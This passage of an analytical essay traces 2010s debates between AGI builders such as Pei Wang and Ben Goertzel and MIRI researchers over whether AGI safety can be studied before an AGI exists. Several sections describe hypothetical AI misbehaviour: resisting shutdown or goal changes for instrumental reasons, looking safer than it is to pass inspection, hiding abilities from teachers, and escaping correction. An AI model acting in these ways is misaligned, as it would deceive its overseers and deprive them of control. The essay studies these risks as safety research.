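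Wang did not regard goal alienation, in which a means becomes an end in itself, as simply a fault. It happens when people save for a comfortable old age and then cannot bear to spend the money, but it also explains why people enjoy art and games and why many scientists love their work for its own sake. Goertzel had looked for ways to limit goal drift, but Wang thought that banning goal alienation would mean banning intelligence.

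That conclusion is too strong. A system with limited memory cannot track the origins of all its goals, but it might track those of a few important ones. The greenhouse system could use a limited amount of time and memory to check once a day whether keeping the tank full was still helping the tomatoes. Wang is right that such checks would sometimes fail, because the system's beliefs about what helps tomatoes might be wrong. But designers could still influence how far its goals drift, even if they could not prevent all drift.

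### Whether a capable AGI would protect its goals

Muehlhauser agreed that an AGI's instrumental goals, the ones it pursues as means, would change with experience. For example, a capable greenhouse system whose final goal was healthy tomatoes would stop hoarding water once hoarding harmed the tomatoes. But he thought an AGI's final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, were different. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an agent protects its final goals in order to achieve them, a version of the argument Yudkowsky and colleagues had illustrated with Gandhi and the pill. Muehlhauser also thought that people could predict what a capable agent would achieve without predicting its every action. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to play through Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes, he would be fairly confident that it would succeed.

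Nine days earlier, Wang had objected to the kind of agent he thought Muehlhauser was reasoning about, giving AIXI as an example. AIXI is a mathematical ideal devised by Marcus Hutter that considers every computable explanation of its experience and chooses the best action. No real computer could run it. Wang said that NARS does not approximate AIXI, and that most of what Muehlhauser said about AIXI was hardly relevant to NARS. By Wang's definition, AIXI is not intelligent because it never runs short of resources. Muehlhauser replied that his own definition, the efficient use of resources to achieve goals, covered both kinds of system. Wang closed the dialogue the day after Muehlhauser raised the point about final goals, and did not respond to it there.

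Wang's objection works against conclusions that depend on unlimited computing power, but an agent does not need unlimited computing power to protect a goal. Someone who has given up drinking may avoid a friend's parties because he can foresee that they would weaken his resolve, though his foresight is limited and he sometimes goes anyway. An AGI with limited resources might protect its goals in the same unreliable way and get better at it as it learned.

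Wang gave a fuller answer in a conference paper later that year, *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), which cites Bostrom's article. He criticised Yudkowsky's assumption that an AI might keep its goals knowably stable through many self-modifications, arguing that a system with limited resources cannot accurately know the consequences of its actions. He accepted Omohundro's prediction that AGIs would very probably form goals of protecting themselves and acquiring resources, but denied that they would pursue those goals regardless of the consequences. Everybody has some goals that would be dangerous if pursued without regard to anything else, and Wang proposed to keep such goals from becoming dominant rather than from forming.

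Wang and Muehlhauser disagree partly because they classify goals differently. Wang's "original" describes where a goal came from, while Muehlhauser's "final" describes how the agent treats it now. Once the full tank has become an end in itself, it is a derived goal in Wang's terms and a final goal in Muehlhauser's. By Bostrom's argument, the system then has a reason to protect the full tank but no reason to return to the tomatoes. A goal such as "keep caring about the tomatoes" would also be another derived goal in NARS and would have to compete with the rest.

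This is a problem for anyone who relies on education to make an AGI safe. If an AGI's goals keep drifting after it matures, the effects of a good upbringing may wear off. If it begins to protect its goals as it becomes more capable, the effects of its upbringing may last, whether good or bad, and its teachers may not be able to correct it. The timing of that change would matter a great deal, but neither Wang nor Muehlhauser discussed it.

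### What education could do

Wang's book describes how he expected a NARS system to be educated. Programmers write a fixed core containing the system's rules of reasoning, connect it to tools or sensors, and may load some initial beliefs and goals into its memory. A tutor then controls what the system experiences until it is "mature" enough to learn on its own in an unrestricted environment. Wang also expected other agents to shape its goals by encouraging goals that helped them and discouraging goals that harmed them. He wrote in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that a system has to adjust its goals to some extent to stay in a society. As with Goertzel's early systems, it might stop behaving well once it no longer needs other people.

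Wang thought an AGI would interpret and reorganise what it was taught rather than simply store it, so its teachers would need to understand how it normally processes information. Parents raise children without any theory of the brain, but they were once children themselves and can draw on thousands of years of other people's experience. An AGI's first teachers would have neither advantage, so they would need to understand the system more than parents need a theory of the brain. This difference supports Wang's argument, but it makes his comparison with parents less reassuring.

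Wang's distinction between education and design is also less sharp than it looks. He noted in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that people could copy the memory of a well-educated system into a new one, which could then skip its education. The manufacturer would be installing the results of education along with the software. Muehlhauser told Wang that the most promising approach to Friendly AI he knew of would have the machine learn human values and work out what people would want if they knew more. Muehlhauser could not tell whether they disagreed about education, but they did disagree about how much designers could decide in advance about how a machine learns from its teachers.

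### A theory of the system and a copy of it

Wang told Muehlhauser that people who do not know how to build an AGI have "no chance" of knowing how to make it safe. Muehlhauser answered that most of the open safety problems on his list did not depend on knowing how to build one. Even if Wang is right, people can know how to build a system without having built it, so Wang's argument supports the need for a theory of the system more directly than the need for a working prototype.

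Wang's own work on goal alienation is a good example. He described how NARS stores and processes goals, and used this to explain why it would let derived goals break away from the original ones. He did not have to raise a NARS system to maturity and watch this happen. If his explanation is correct, studying the design produced substantial knowledge about the safety of such a system.

More recent work on NARS also shows that a careful reader can find safety problems in a design without running it. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) points out that the NARS logic still does not specify how to represent avoiding an event. The usual convention is to treat avoidance as a negated goal, but the paper uses a simple example in the logic to argue that this leads to a paradox. It also questions whether the rules for calculating a derived goal's desirability have been properly justified, especially in two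 versions of the software, OpenNARS and ONA. An AGI that reasoned badly about avoidance could be dangerous. The system in the greenhouse example, for instance, relies on these desirability calculations and has to treat draining the tank as something to avoid.

Wang thought that nobody could prove a good theory of AGI education in advance by reasoning alone, and he is probably right. People may learn from a design how goals compete, but they would have to teach a working system to find out which lessons it misunderstands and how often a tutor has to repeat them. Still, Wang said only that people would learn "most" of the theory from baby AGIs, so they might learn some of it beforehand, perhaps including which experiments would be dangerous.

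Wang could reply that in software, a theory of a system is hard to separate from a working copy of it. An engineer can design a bridge in full detail without any steel, but someone who has specified a program in full detail has nearly written it, and anyone with a computer can then run it. People may therefore have an AGI soon after they know how to build one. This is a good reason to doubt that they would pause before building it, but it does not show that they would learn nothing if they did.

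Existing versions of NARS are a long way from baby AGIs. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) translates reasoning problems from ordinary language into Narsese, the formal language of NARS, and runs them on ONA. Its benchmark keeps only the problems that ONA answered correctly. This is a sensible way to check translations, but it gives no evidence of how a NARS system would turn out after years of education.

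### If education cannot guarantee safety

Wang said that controlling an AGI's experience would not guarantee its safety. One reader of the dialogue argued that people are already bad at raising children and an AGI would be far less predictable, so trying to raise one sounded "deeply irresponsible". The same reader pointed out that Wang had given a reason not to fund safety research, if safety is impossible, but no reason to keep funding capabilities research. Another replied that most children grow up to be average people, not Genghis Khan. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with far more than human power.

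The best reply Wang could make is that a guarantee is the wrong standard. Nobody can guarantee that a child will not become a criminal, but we can't infer from this how likely the child is to become one. Wang wrote that AI, like most technology, is neither foolproof nor inevitably harmful, and that an intelligent species does not abandon research "just because it may go wrong". Goertzel and Pitt similarly thought that people could improve the odds without a guarantee, and so had options between throttling AGI development and plunging recklessly ahead.

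A machine's teachers would also have some advantages over parents. One reader pointed out that they could monitor its thoughts, raise it in a virtual world and copy the machines that turned out well. Wang's proposal to keep dangerous goals from dominating would give them something specific to watch for. But copying would also reproduce any fault the teachers had missed, and Wang's plan ends with the machine leaving training for an environment that nobody controls.

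This reply is reasonable if the harm from a badly raised AGI is limited. Parents can accept the risk of raising a criminal because one criminal can usually do only limited damage, and society has ways of dealing with him. Wang did not show in the dialogue that the same would be true of an AGI. He put the burden of proof on the other side, saying that nobody had evidence or arguments that justified asking others to slow their research for the sake of safety. When Muehlhauser asked whether he would say the same about research to make bird flu deadlier, Wang did not answer directly.

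### "Safe Baby AGI"

Three years later, Wang joined Jordi Bieger and Kristinn Thórisson, both of Reykjavik University, in writing *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), a short paper that tried to show why the early experiments would be safe. They went further than Wang had in the dialogue, writing that until people can study running AGI systems, any proposal about their safety "can only be based on weak conjecture". This comes close to the necessity claim. They argued that nobody could predict the long-term behaviour of an adaptive system in a complex environment, even with its full source code.

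Bieger and colleagues based their argument for safety on how the first AGI would have to begin. Programmers could not write in everything an adult knows, so it would start like a child, with only the knowledge and resources its makers gave it. To become a threat, it would need more hardware, better software, or new knowledge and skills. Reading and internet access would together open up a vast amount of knowledge, so its makers could withhold one or the other. They could also confine it, monitor it, reset it or raise it in a virtual world. Bieger and colleagues argued that a baby could not charm its guards or hide its abilities, which critics of such measures usually imagine the machine doing. They thought it would not be hard to notice a baby that was radically improving itself, and that no one expected an AGI to go from harmless to catastrophic in a single step. People could let it develop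 only as far as they were comfortable with.

Bieger and colleagues also doubted that a more developed AGI would attack humanity. They thought it was unlikely to consider using skills it had never learned. With limited resources and many competing goals, it might never think of attacking, or might regard people as valuable partners. If it did consider an attack, it would know that it could fail and might be destroyed as a result, and that a stronger AI might be lying in wait. Its teachers could explain these risks and show it peaceful ways of achieving its goals.

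These are sensible reasons to think that a very early system would be fairly safe. But they are predictions about systems that did not exist, and if every proposal about AGI safety is weak conjecture, this one is too. The word "baby" can also mislead, because human babies lack both knowledge and mature powers of reasoning. Wang had written that a NARS system's intelligence comes from its fixed core and is there from the start, while its capabilities grow with experience. A new NARS system would therefore lack knowledge but already have mature powers of reasoning, and it might learn much faster than its teachers expected. However, its core does not change during its life, so it could not suddenly become more intelligent by improving that core. Bieger and colleagues allowed that an AGI might have "powerful mechanisms for self-improvement", and such a system would not have that protection.

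The paper gives people good reason to begin the experiment but little guidance on how to recognise when to end it. That would be the hardest decision, and it would come later, once the AGI was no longer a baby. Teachers who let it develop only as far as they felt comfortable would need to know when their comfort was no longer justified, and an AGI able to hide its abilities would be the most likely to reassure them.

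### Wang's recent statements

Wang was still teaching at Temple in 2026. His homepage, *Dr. Pei Wang*, lists a new book in Chinese whose title translates as *Intelligence Theory: The Logic of Adaptation*, so he has kept the idea behind his 2012 argument. In the abstract of an undated talk, Wang wrote that NARS offers a "fundamentally different vision of AGI" from the one implied by today's large language models. The notes to Owl Byte's podcast interview, *Exploring Artificial General Intelligence with Professor Pei Wang*, describe NARS as needing neither massive datasets nor extraordinary computing power. Neither the abstract nor the notes discuss safety, but both affect his case.

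If AGI needs only modest computers, many people could raise one, including people who would educate it carelessly. Bieger and colleagues explicitly left human misuse out of their paper. And if NARS differs fundamentally from language models, experience with one may reveal little about the other. Wang told Muehlhauser that a notion of AGI broad enough to include very different designs might support no interesting conclusions. By that reasoning, people who raised a baby NARS would learn mainly how to raise NARS, which would help make the first real AGI safe only if it were the same kind of system.

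## Whether people who had built nothing had grounds for their claims

Wang wanted people to understand how an AGI works before they theorised about its safety. The builders also had a more personal complaint about the people warning them that success would kill everybody. Those people had never built anything resembling an AGI, so the builders found it hard to see how they could know.

The claim that people who have built nothing lack the standing to speak confidently about AGI safety has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, nobody can know anything substantial about AGI safety without having built an AGI. In the weak form, people who have built nothing may know something, but they must set out their argument in writing before they are entitled to sound confident. A theorist who writes a good paper satisfies the weak form but not the strong one.

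Goertzel held the weak form. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel, he said he wanted a carefully argued philosophy paper from the Institute, and he did not ask it to build anything first. His model was David Chalmers's recent paper on whether machine intelligence would surpass ours in the next couple of centuries. He thought a mathematical argument would be better still, but perhaps not yet feasible.

Wang came closer to the strong form, though he asked theorists to understand how to build an AGI, not to have built one. On 10 April 2012, in Muehlhauser and Wang, he wrote that people without the right idea of how to build an AGI were "very unlikely" to know how to make it safe. Two days later he wrote that they had no chance of knowing. He also thought nobody yet knew enough about AGI safety to reach a sure conclusion, which would apply to builders as much as to theorists. In 2015 he and his co-authors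 went further and very nearly took the strong form, calling every safety proposal weak conjecture until people had running AGI systems to study.

Other AI researchers asked for less. Hibbard had earlier complained, in *SIAI critique*, that the Institute relied too much on Bayesian reasoning, which updates beliefs by the rules of probability, and too little on learning from experience. But he wanted an analysis of safe AI to rest only on "a sufficient model of intelligence", which a theorist can have without building a machine. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, said that Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, had told AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky. The report is second-hand, but if it is accurate, at least one well-placed builder did not think Yudkowsky had to build something to be worth hearing.

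### The exchange with Anna Salamon

In 2010 Goertzel and his father, a sociology professor, taught a course on the Singularity at Rutgers University. Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Institute, gave a guest lecture. Two years later Goertzel paraphrased the discussion from memory for Muehlhauser, though he said a recording existed.

By Goertzel's account, Salamon told the students that a superhuman AGI made without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she answered that a mind picked at random from all possible minds had effectively no chance of being friendly to humans. He objected that nobody meant to build a random mind. He and others meant to give a machine friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like way of thinking, then raise it carefully and make it part of society. Salamon replied that he had to admit some risk that such a machine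 would destroy humanity, and that with so much at stake it was better to be safe than sorry. Goertzel said he had had much the same argument with five other people connected with the Institute, including Yudkowsky.

Goertzel was right that the argument about random minds does not establish Salamon's conclusion. A random string of letters is almost never a poem, yet people often write poems. But a builder can miss the target without choosing at random. Someone writing a love poem in a language she has studied for a month will do far better than random letters and may still insult the person she loves. The chance of success depends on both the size of the target and how accurately builders can aim, and Salamon addressed only the size.

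Goertzel wrote in his October 2010 post that human values were fairly robust, since they have changed a great deal over time and already take many forms. He also thought that people could convey them by teaching. People at the Institute thought that human values were complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly the right values might still do terrible things. These disagreements are better subjects for an argument than random minds, because they concern the machines that people actually meant to build.

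Goertzel asked the Institute to publicly withdraw the claim, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was a common intuition among its people with no rigorous argument behind it. He did not mind their having the intuition, but he objected that they announced it with great confidence and, when he challenged them, retreated to the platitude that the risk was above zero. He was also annoyed that they were telling people he personally was on course to destroy humanity.

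Muehlhauser replied the same day, 11 March 2012, and conceded that nobody had published a satisfactory argument for the claim. He found this frustrating too, and wished that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written something like Chalmers's paper ten years earlier. He promised to write up clear arguments, either for this claim or for "whatever I end up believing" once he had tried to formalise them.

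Goertzel thanked Muehlhauser for a "genuinely rational response", but he had wanted the Institute to admit that no rigorous argument existed, and Muehlhauser admitted only that nobody had published one. People at the Institute had often told Goertzel that the argument was implicit in Yudkowsky's blog and that he would find it if he studied it long and hard enough. That doesn't help a critic much, because he cannot tell which premise he is supposed to reject. Muehlhauser also conceded, without being asked, that writing the argument out might change his own mind.

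Under the weak form of the standing claim, the Institute's people were not entitled in early 2012 to say that disaster was almost certain, though they might still have been right. Goertzel suspected that they would find huge holes in the argument when they tried to write it down, but he could not know without seeing the attempt.

Muehlhauser had high hopes for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014. Goertzel (2015) discussed it at length, together with Yudkowsky's collected essays, in an article named after the book. Bostrom had not built an AGI either, but Goertzel now had a detailed argument to answer.

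### Judging an argument without its author

One reader of the 2012 dialogue found it strange that anyone thought the argument was missing, because it seemed simple enough to state in a comment. The reader's version goes roughly like this:

1. A hard takeoff would very quickly make an AI as powerful as a god.
2. During the takeoff, the AI would come to understand its own workings and fix its goals permanently.
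3. Unless those goals included everything that matters to people, the results would be horrible.
4. An AI has little or no chance of arriving at human values by itself.

The objections to this reader's four-step argument would be the same whether the reader had built AGIs or had never written a program. If an AI preserved everything people care about except chess, the world would be poorer but hardly horrible, so step 3 needs a reason to expect worse omissions than that. Step 4 is about an AI that gets no help, but Goertzel meant to teach his. Wang would have rejected step 2, because he thought that an intelligent system's goals keep changing.

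An author's record matters more when readers have to take something on trust. Goertzel mentioned in the dialogue that he believed in precognition and other psychic phenomena. One reader, who knew that he also believed in hard takeoffs, asked whether this was a reason to take hard takeoffs slightly less seriously. Another replied that it depended on how much the reader had been relying on Goertzel's opinion. This is sensible, and it applies equally to a builder's good record. Goertzel's opinion that progress to human-level AGI would be fairly gradual deserved some weight because he had been refining his design since about 1996. His experience did not strengthen or weaken his objection about random minds, because anyone can check that objection for themselves.

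The builders' experience was also limited, since none of them had an AGI. In another post from October 2010, Goertzel wrote that he sincerely believed he had "a recipe for creating a human-level thinking machine". He estimated that a team of 33 people could use it to make an AGI toddler for $25 million in about five years, though it might take seven or eight. His colleagues had implemented less than half of the design, and had chosen much of that part because it was useful for his company's commercial projects.

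Goertzel found that potential donors were sympathetic but not confident enough to give money. He complained that if they asked an AI expert at their local university, they would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away. He and his colleagues had just finished a 900-page book about the design, with a careful qualitative argument for the whole and detailed formal treatments of some parts. He admitted that the book did not prove the project would succeed.

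Goertzel wanted people to believe a confident claim about a machine that nobody had built, based on a long written argument. This was consistent with the weak form of the standing claim, the only form he held, because he had written his argument down. Under the strong form, his donors would have had to disregard his book and wait for a toddler-level prototype.

Reassuring claims about AGI also relied on evidence from other kinds of mind. J. Storrs Hall conjectured in his 2007 book *Beyond AI* that an especially intelligent machine would have especially good goals. As MIRI noted in a post about the groundwork for AGI safety, he based this on the fact that more intelligent people are less likely to be criminals. This evidence is about humans, who share a great deal besides intelligence. If theorists may not draw conclusions about AGI from other kinds of mind, Hall may not either.

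### How much evidence a warning needs

Goertzel wrote in 2010 that pointing out a frightening possibility is very different from arguing that it is likely. He was right, but an unlikely danger can still be a good reason to wait.

Suppose a team can finish its AGI now or study the risks for longer. Let *B* be what people gain if it finishes now and all goes well, *L* what they lose if there is a catastrophe, and *p* the probability of catastrophe. If we ignore the benefits of finishing later and assume that waiting would remove the danger, finishing now is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *L*, which means *p* must be less than *B* / (*B* + *L*). If the loss would be 99 times as great as the gain, *p* must be below one percent. The team and anyone who wants it to wait would then both need good reason for their view of whether the risk is above or below one percent.

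Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he would stop work if somebody gave him a rational argument that it was "most probably" going to be destructive. In this calculation, a threshold of one half for *p* makes sense only if the gain from finishing now is as large as the loss from a catastrophe. That threshold seems far too high when the loss is the human race, though Goertzel believed that humanity might not survive its other technologies without AGI to help, which would make *B* very large too. He could also deny that waiting would remove much of the danger, since he doubted that anyone could ever prove a practical AGI safe. So the two sides could agree on the probability of a catastrophe and still disagree about whether to wait.

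The calculation does not justify Salamon's remark about being safe rather than sorry. Goertzel imagined aliens who were watching the Earth and would eat everyone once humans reached an IQ of 333. Nobody can prove that there are no such aliens, but people shouldn't cut their education short because of that possibility. Someone who warns of a risk has to give some reason, such as a plausible way for things to go wrong, to think that the risk is high enough to matter and not merely above zero.

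That reason can be much less than a proof, just as the walker's companion could warn against the mushroom without proving it poisonous. But the Institute's people had gone well beyond a warning. To be almost sure that every AGI built without a theory of Friendliness would end in disaster, they had to rule out every way one might turn out well, including a good upbringing, a slow takeoff and luck. They needed about as much evidence for this as Goertzel would have needed to promise that OpenCog was safe.

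Wang put the burden of proof on the people asking others to slow down. This has some merit in ordinary science, where people can usually correct their mistakes, but it is less persuasive if people could not recover from a single mistake. The Institute still had to show that such a mistake was a serious possibility, and whether it could do so depends largely on what people can know about an AGI before one exists.

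### What people want

Muehlhauser thought people could study some safety problems without knowing how to build an AGI, including the problem of finding out what people want. Nobody can tell a machine of any design to do what people want without knowing what that is. Philosophers can work on this, and so can AI researchers who study how software might learn people's preferences.

Some of this work needed only ordinary software. On 27 October 2013, according to MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with three outsiders: Karnofsky, of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), an edited transcript of the meeting, Steinhardt described programs that learned a driver's preferences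 by watching an expert drive. Such a program looks for preferences that would explain the driver's choices. It might conclude that she likes smooth roads with good grip, dislikes bumpy and slippery ones, and very much dislikes leaving the road.

Yudkowsky said he would be very impressed if the program had come up with the idea of slipperiness by itself. It had not, because the programmers had classified the roads in advance. The program could learn how much the driver cared about things somebody had already listed, but human values include many that nobody has thought to list.

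Yudkowsky had a theoretical reason for expecting the rest to be hard. He thought that a learning machine would form a category accurately if mistakes about it led to wrong predictions. A machine that expected things to fall upwards, for instance, would soon see its predictions fail. He contrasted this with the question of whether Terri Schiavo was a person. Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought in court over whether to keep her alive. Two machines might describe her condition identically and predict the same future, yet only one might classify her as a person, and no failed prediction would show which was wrong.

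Steinhardt replied that a machine would form such categories anyway, because it would need them to predict what people do. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would learn what gets people to agree to things, which includes all the ways of fooling them. Steinhardt thought that an efficient machine would separate the different reasons people have for agreeing, such as careful thought and emotional appeals. People's actual desires would then be one of perhaps a thousand categories in the machine's model of them, though the machine might not treat that category as special.

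This discussion produced a useful distinction without any prototype. A machine may know what people want and still not act on it, so a test of what it knows is not a test of its goals. But discussion could not show which categories a learning machine would form. People would learn more about that by training and examining a moderately capable system, which would not have to be an AGI, than by more discussion.

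### Similar means to different ends

Muehlhauser's most ambitious claim about unbuilt machines was that AGIs with very different goals would seek similar means, an argument he took from Omohundro and Bostrom. Whether an AGI's goal is to prove theorems, run a port or breed orchids, it will achieve more if it keeps running, has more computing power and keeps that goal. If it can work this out and acts on it, then even without being told to, it will try to avoid being switched off, acquire resources and resist changes to its goal.

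A machine can have a reason to resist being switched off almost whatever its goal is. Suppose the orchid-breeding machine has an 80 percent chance of producing a blue orchid if it stays on, and a 10 percent chance if it is switched off and a human assistant takes over. Staying on raises the chance of success by 70 percentage points, so the machine has a reason to resist unless resisting would lower the chance by more than that. The same calculation applies to goals involving theorems or ships, but not to a machine whose goal is to stop at five o'clock, or to one that cares more about obeying its owner than about orchids.

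MIRI derived another warning from the same kind of reasoning. To be useful, an AGI has to model the world, including its programmers. Whether it reaches its goals will depend partly on what they believe, so it can choose actions to influence their beliefs, and may try to look safer than it is if this helps it pass an inspection. Anyone who will test an early AGI can learn about this specific risk before the AGI exists.

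The argument gives a reason that many machines would have, but no measure of how strongly it would influence any particular one. Goertzel doubted that the argument would apply to real AGIs. When Muehlhauser asked him whether a superintelligent machine would ever change its sole aim of rearranging every molecule into the shape of Mickey Mouse, Goertzel answered that such a machine might be impossible. He reasoned that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing power, so a real machine might do much of its thinking through implicit processes that no goal directs, and might drift away from a goal that stupid. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this and pointed out that Muehlhauser had none to show that the machine was possible.

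Wang thought that a notion of AGI that covered very different designs might support no interesting conclusions. The argument about similar means is probably the best counterexample. It assumes only that a machine has lasting goals and some ability to plan, and its conclusion would matter a great deal. Its weakness is that people may have to examine a particular machine to find out how well it fits that description.

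### Exploratory engineering

In a 2014 article for *Communications of the ACM*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard discussed "exploratory engineering" in AI. Testing and formal verification require a particular system. Exploratory engineers instead describe a broad class of possible systems mathematically and try to predict how those systems would behave.

MIRI's post mentions two problems that researchers had found in this way, both about an AI that rewrites itself. In the "Löbian obstacle", the AI will hand over to a new version of itself only if it can prove that the new version will act safely. The new version will act only when it can prove that the action is safe, so the old version has to show that whatever the new one proves is true. If both use the same logic, the old version has to show within that logic that everything provable in it is true.

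A theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents an AI from proving that a successor using the same logic will prove only true statements. If a logic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can already prove S. A logic that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. The AI can avoid this problem by giving its successor a weaker logic, but each later successor would then need a weaker logic still, which makes this a poor method of self-improvement.

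The "procrastination paradox" comes from trusting a successor too easily. Suppose an AI has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. It can wait until tomorrow if it can prove that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, as does every version after it, so the button never gets pressed.

Nobody had to build a self-improving machine to discover these problems. Running one for a while might not have revealed the second, because a machine that always puts off a task looks much like one that is about to do it. But the models are very simple, and a real AGI might not decide anything by formal proof. MIRI claimed only that similar obstacles "may arise" in real systems. As with GOLEM, the theorists had learned what would happen if a machine met certain conditions, but not whether a real machine would meet them.

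In its post, MIRI also described a formal proof about a finished AGI as especially strong evidence, but not certainty, because the proof depends on assumptions that may be false. Goertzel had similarly observed in 2010 that a proof of safety based on current physics might become worthless when physics was next revised.

### Covert channels

MIRI's main historical example of early work that proved useful was the study of covert channels. A covert channel sends information through something that nobody meant to carry messages. Suppose a program on a company's computer can read everyone's salary, but a security system stops it from sending data. The program could keep the processor busy for a second to signal a one and leave it idle for a second to signal a zero. Another program, with no access to the salaries, could work out the digits from how slowly its own work ran.

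According to MIRI, researchers successfully studied such channels decades before anyone saw them in use. They could do so because they knew how programs share a processor, which implies that one program can affect another's speed. They could look for these channels in a design and estimate how much information each could carry, but they couldn't tell which ones attackers would choose, or whether attackers would use them at all when bribing a clerk might be easier.

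This is a good reply to the strong form of the standing claim, since people learned about a danger before they encountered it. But these researchers were predicting a new use of computers they already had, and could write two programs to try it, whereas AGI theorists were trying to predict the behaviour of a machine that did not exist.

Another of MIRI's examples, codes that would resist quantum computers, is closer in this respect. Cryptographers began working on them long before anyone had a quantum computer powerful enough to break the codes in ordinary use. But they had a precise mathematical description of what a quantum computer does, whereas AGI researchers did not even agree on a definition of intelligence. MIRI accepted that its examples did not show that early work on AGI would be equally productive, only that people should try some basic research before ruling that out.

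*What I would like the SIAI to publish*, an online forum post from November 2010, argued that the only way to check the Institute's fears against data, without working on AGI directly, was to look for signs of AI built by other civilisations. If life is not unique to Earth, another civilisation might have built a dangerous AI, and a machine that was turning whole star systems into paperclips ought to be visible. Nobody has seen one, so perhaps such machines are not the greatest danger. But a friendly AI that spread through the galaxy should be visible too, and nobody has seen one of those either, so there may simply be no civilisation nearby to build either kind.

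### Learning "from trying to build the systems"

At the October 2013 meeting, MIRI's Muehlhauser seemed to concede the builders' main point. He was explaining why he had moved MIRI's focus from strategy to technical research at the beginning of the year. He expected certain insights to come only from doing research on Friendly AI, not "from a philosopher's chair, but from trying to build the systems". MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript, so these may not be his exact words.

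Muehlhauser gave two examples of what he hoped to learn. The first was how many possible AIs are close to a Friendly one in design but worse than an AI that turns everything into paperclips. An AI with almost the right goals might keep people alive and make them miserable, whereas the paperclip maker would kill them. The second was how much more work it would take to get past these near misses once people knew how to build any AGI. The answers would affect MIRI's strategy, because if near misses are common and terrible, a half-finished attempt at Friendliness might be worse than none.

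"Trying to build" an AGI meant working out a design on paper, not running a prototype. When Karnofsky asked what the researcher Paul Christiano was doing for MIRI, Muehlhauser said that Christiano was developing a theory that combined probability with mathematical logic. Yudkowsky's next task was to write descriptions of open problems, and MIRI's main activity was holding workshops. Muehlhauser expected to learn from the places where these people got stuck. He had come to agree with Wang that people learn about safety by working on how to build an AGI, but he did not think that they had to run one.

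Karnofsky wanted a machine to experiment on. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, he agreed that people would have to solve the philosophical problems, but he thought it was strange to attempt this before they had better tools. He said the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI", and that MIRI had only pure theory. According to MIRI's summary of the meeting, Yudkowsky answered that AI might develop faster than people would like, and that they might have no time left to use much better tools once they had them. He also doubted that anyone could make an AI that was both capable enough to help with these problems and safe to experiment on.

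## The reply that an unsafe prototype is itself the danger

Yudkowsky's doubt that anyone could make an AI both capable enough to be useful and safe enough to experiment on was not new in 2013. He had given most of his reasons five years earlier, in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and the Institute's 2010 overview added a few more. Neither text lists its premises, but the reply to the builders needs four:

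1. A system general enough to teach people the important lessons about AGI may be capable enough to escape their correction.
2. Its intelligence could rise faster than the experimenters could respond.
3. If it then did its worst, nobody could undo the loss.
4. Good behaviour while a system is weak does not show what it will do once it is strong.

If these claims are true, people cannot treat building an early AGI as an ordinary experiment, because nobody would be left to learn from one that killed everyone. A brewer can spoil a hundred batches with a new yeast and still make the next one better. Even when a parachutist dies because she packed her parachute wrongly, other parachutists can learn from her mistake.

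This conclusion is much weaker than the Scary Idea, the claim that disaster was very probable. The first two premises are only about what may happen, so the four premises together support only a warning.

### Losing the ability to correct it

In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky divided an AI's growth into two stages. During development, the programmers are smarter than the AI and can change its code without its consent. Later the AI is smarter than they are. If its goals turn out to be wrong at that point, it may resist correction and will probably win. All the useful trial and error therefore has to happen in the first stage, and the programmers need to know when that stage is about to end.

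Yudkowsky gave several reasons why it might end abruptly. One was that an AI might improve itself. Another was the example of human evolution. Natural selection worked on our ancestors at a roughly steady rate for millions of years and their brains grew gradually, yet people went from caves to skyscrapers within a few tens of thousands of years. He thought an AI's effectiveness might jump in the same way even if human programmers were making all the improvements.

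Yudkowsky also described how a prototype's success could make it dangerous. A promising demonstration might attract another $100 million, which might buy a thousand times as much computing power. He doubted that this would make the AI anything like a thousand times as intelligent, but nobody could calculate how much more intelligent it would become, so he did not want to rely on his doubt.

People might also misjudge how much time they had. On a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, a village idiot and Einstein are close together, though they seem far apart to us. An AI could look stupid for years while it climbed past the mouse and the chimpanzee, then cross the whole human range in a month. Yudkowsky did not find this exact scenario plausible, mainly because he did not expect the climb to be steady. It is still a problem for Goertzel, who expected a hard takeoff only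 after a machine had shown the intelligence of a very clever human. If the human range is narrow, that demonstration might come too late to be a useful warning.

The evolutionary comparison is less alarming than it first appears. The change from caves to skyscrapers took a few tens of thousands of years, which is short for evolution but would be ample time for a team of experimenters. Much of that change also came from people teaching their children and writing things down, and an AI would not necessarily build up knowledge in a sudden burst. But unlike our ancestors, it could copy a great deal of our knowledge very quickly.

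Yudkowsky said he assumed large jumps because he thought they were likely, because he considered the assumption cautious, and because he liked that it discouraged people from building AI without understanding it. Only the first of these is a reason to expect a jump. The builders could fairly object that he adopted the assumption partly because it discouraged plans like theirs. He later acknowledged in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that people had made very little attempt to treat the idea of an intelligence explosion formally.

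The premise about irreversible loss depends on what an escaped AI could do. Yudkowsky imagined a mind that thought a million times faster than a person, so that a week gave it more than 19,000 years of thought. In that week it might get laboratories to make the parts for molecular machines, which it would then use to build whatever it wanted. He stressed that this was only a scenario he had thought of himself. A builder can agree that human extinction would be irreversible and still deny that an artificial toddler could cause it. Most escapes might only damage a computer network and the laboratory's reputation.

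### Smiling faces

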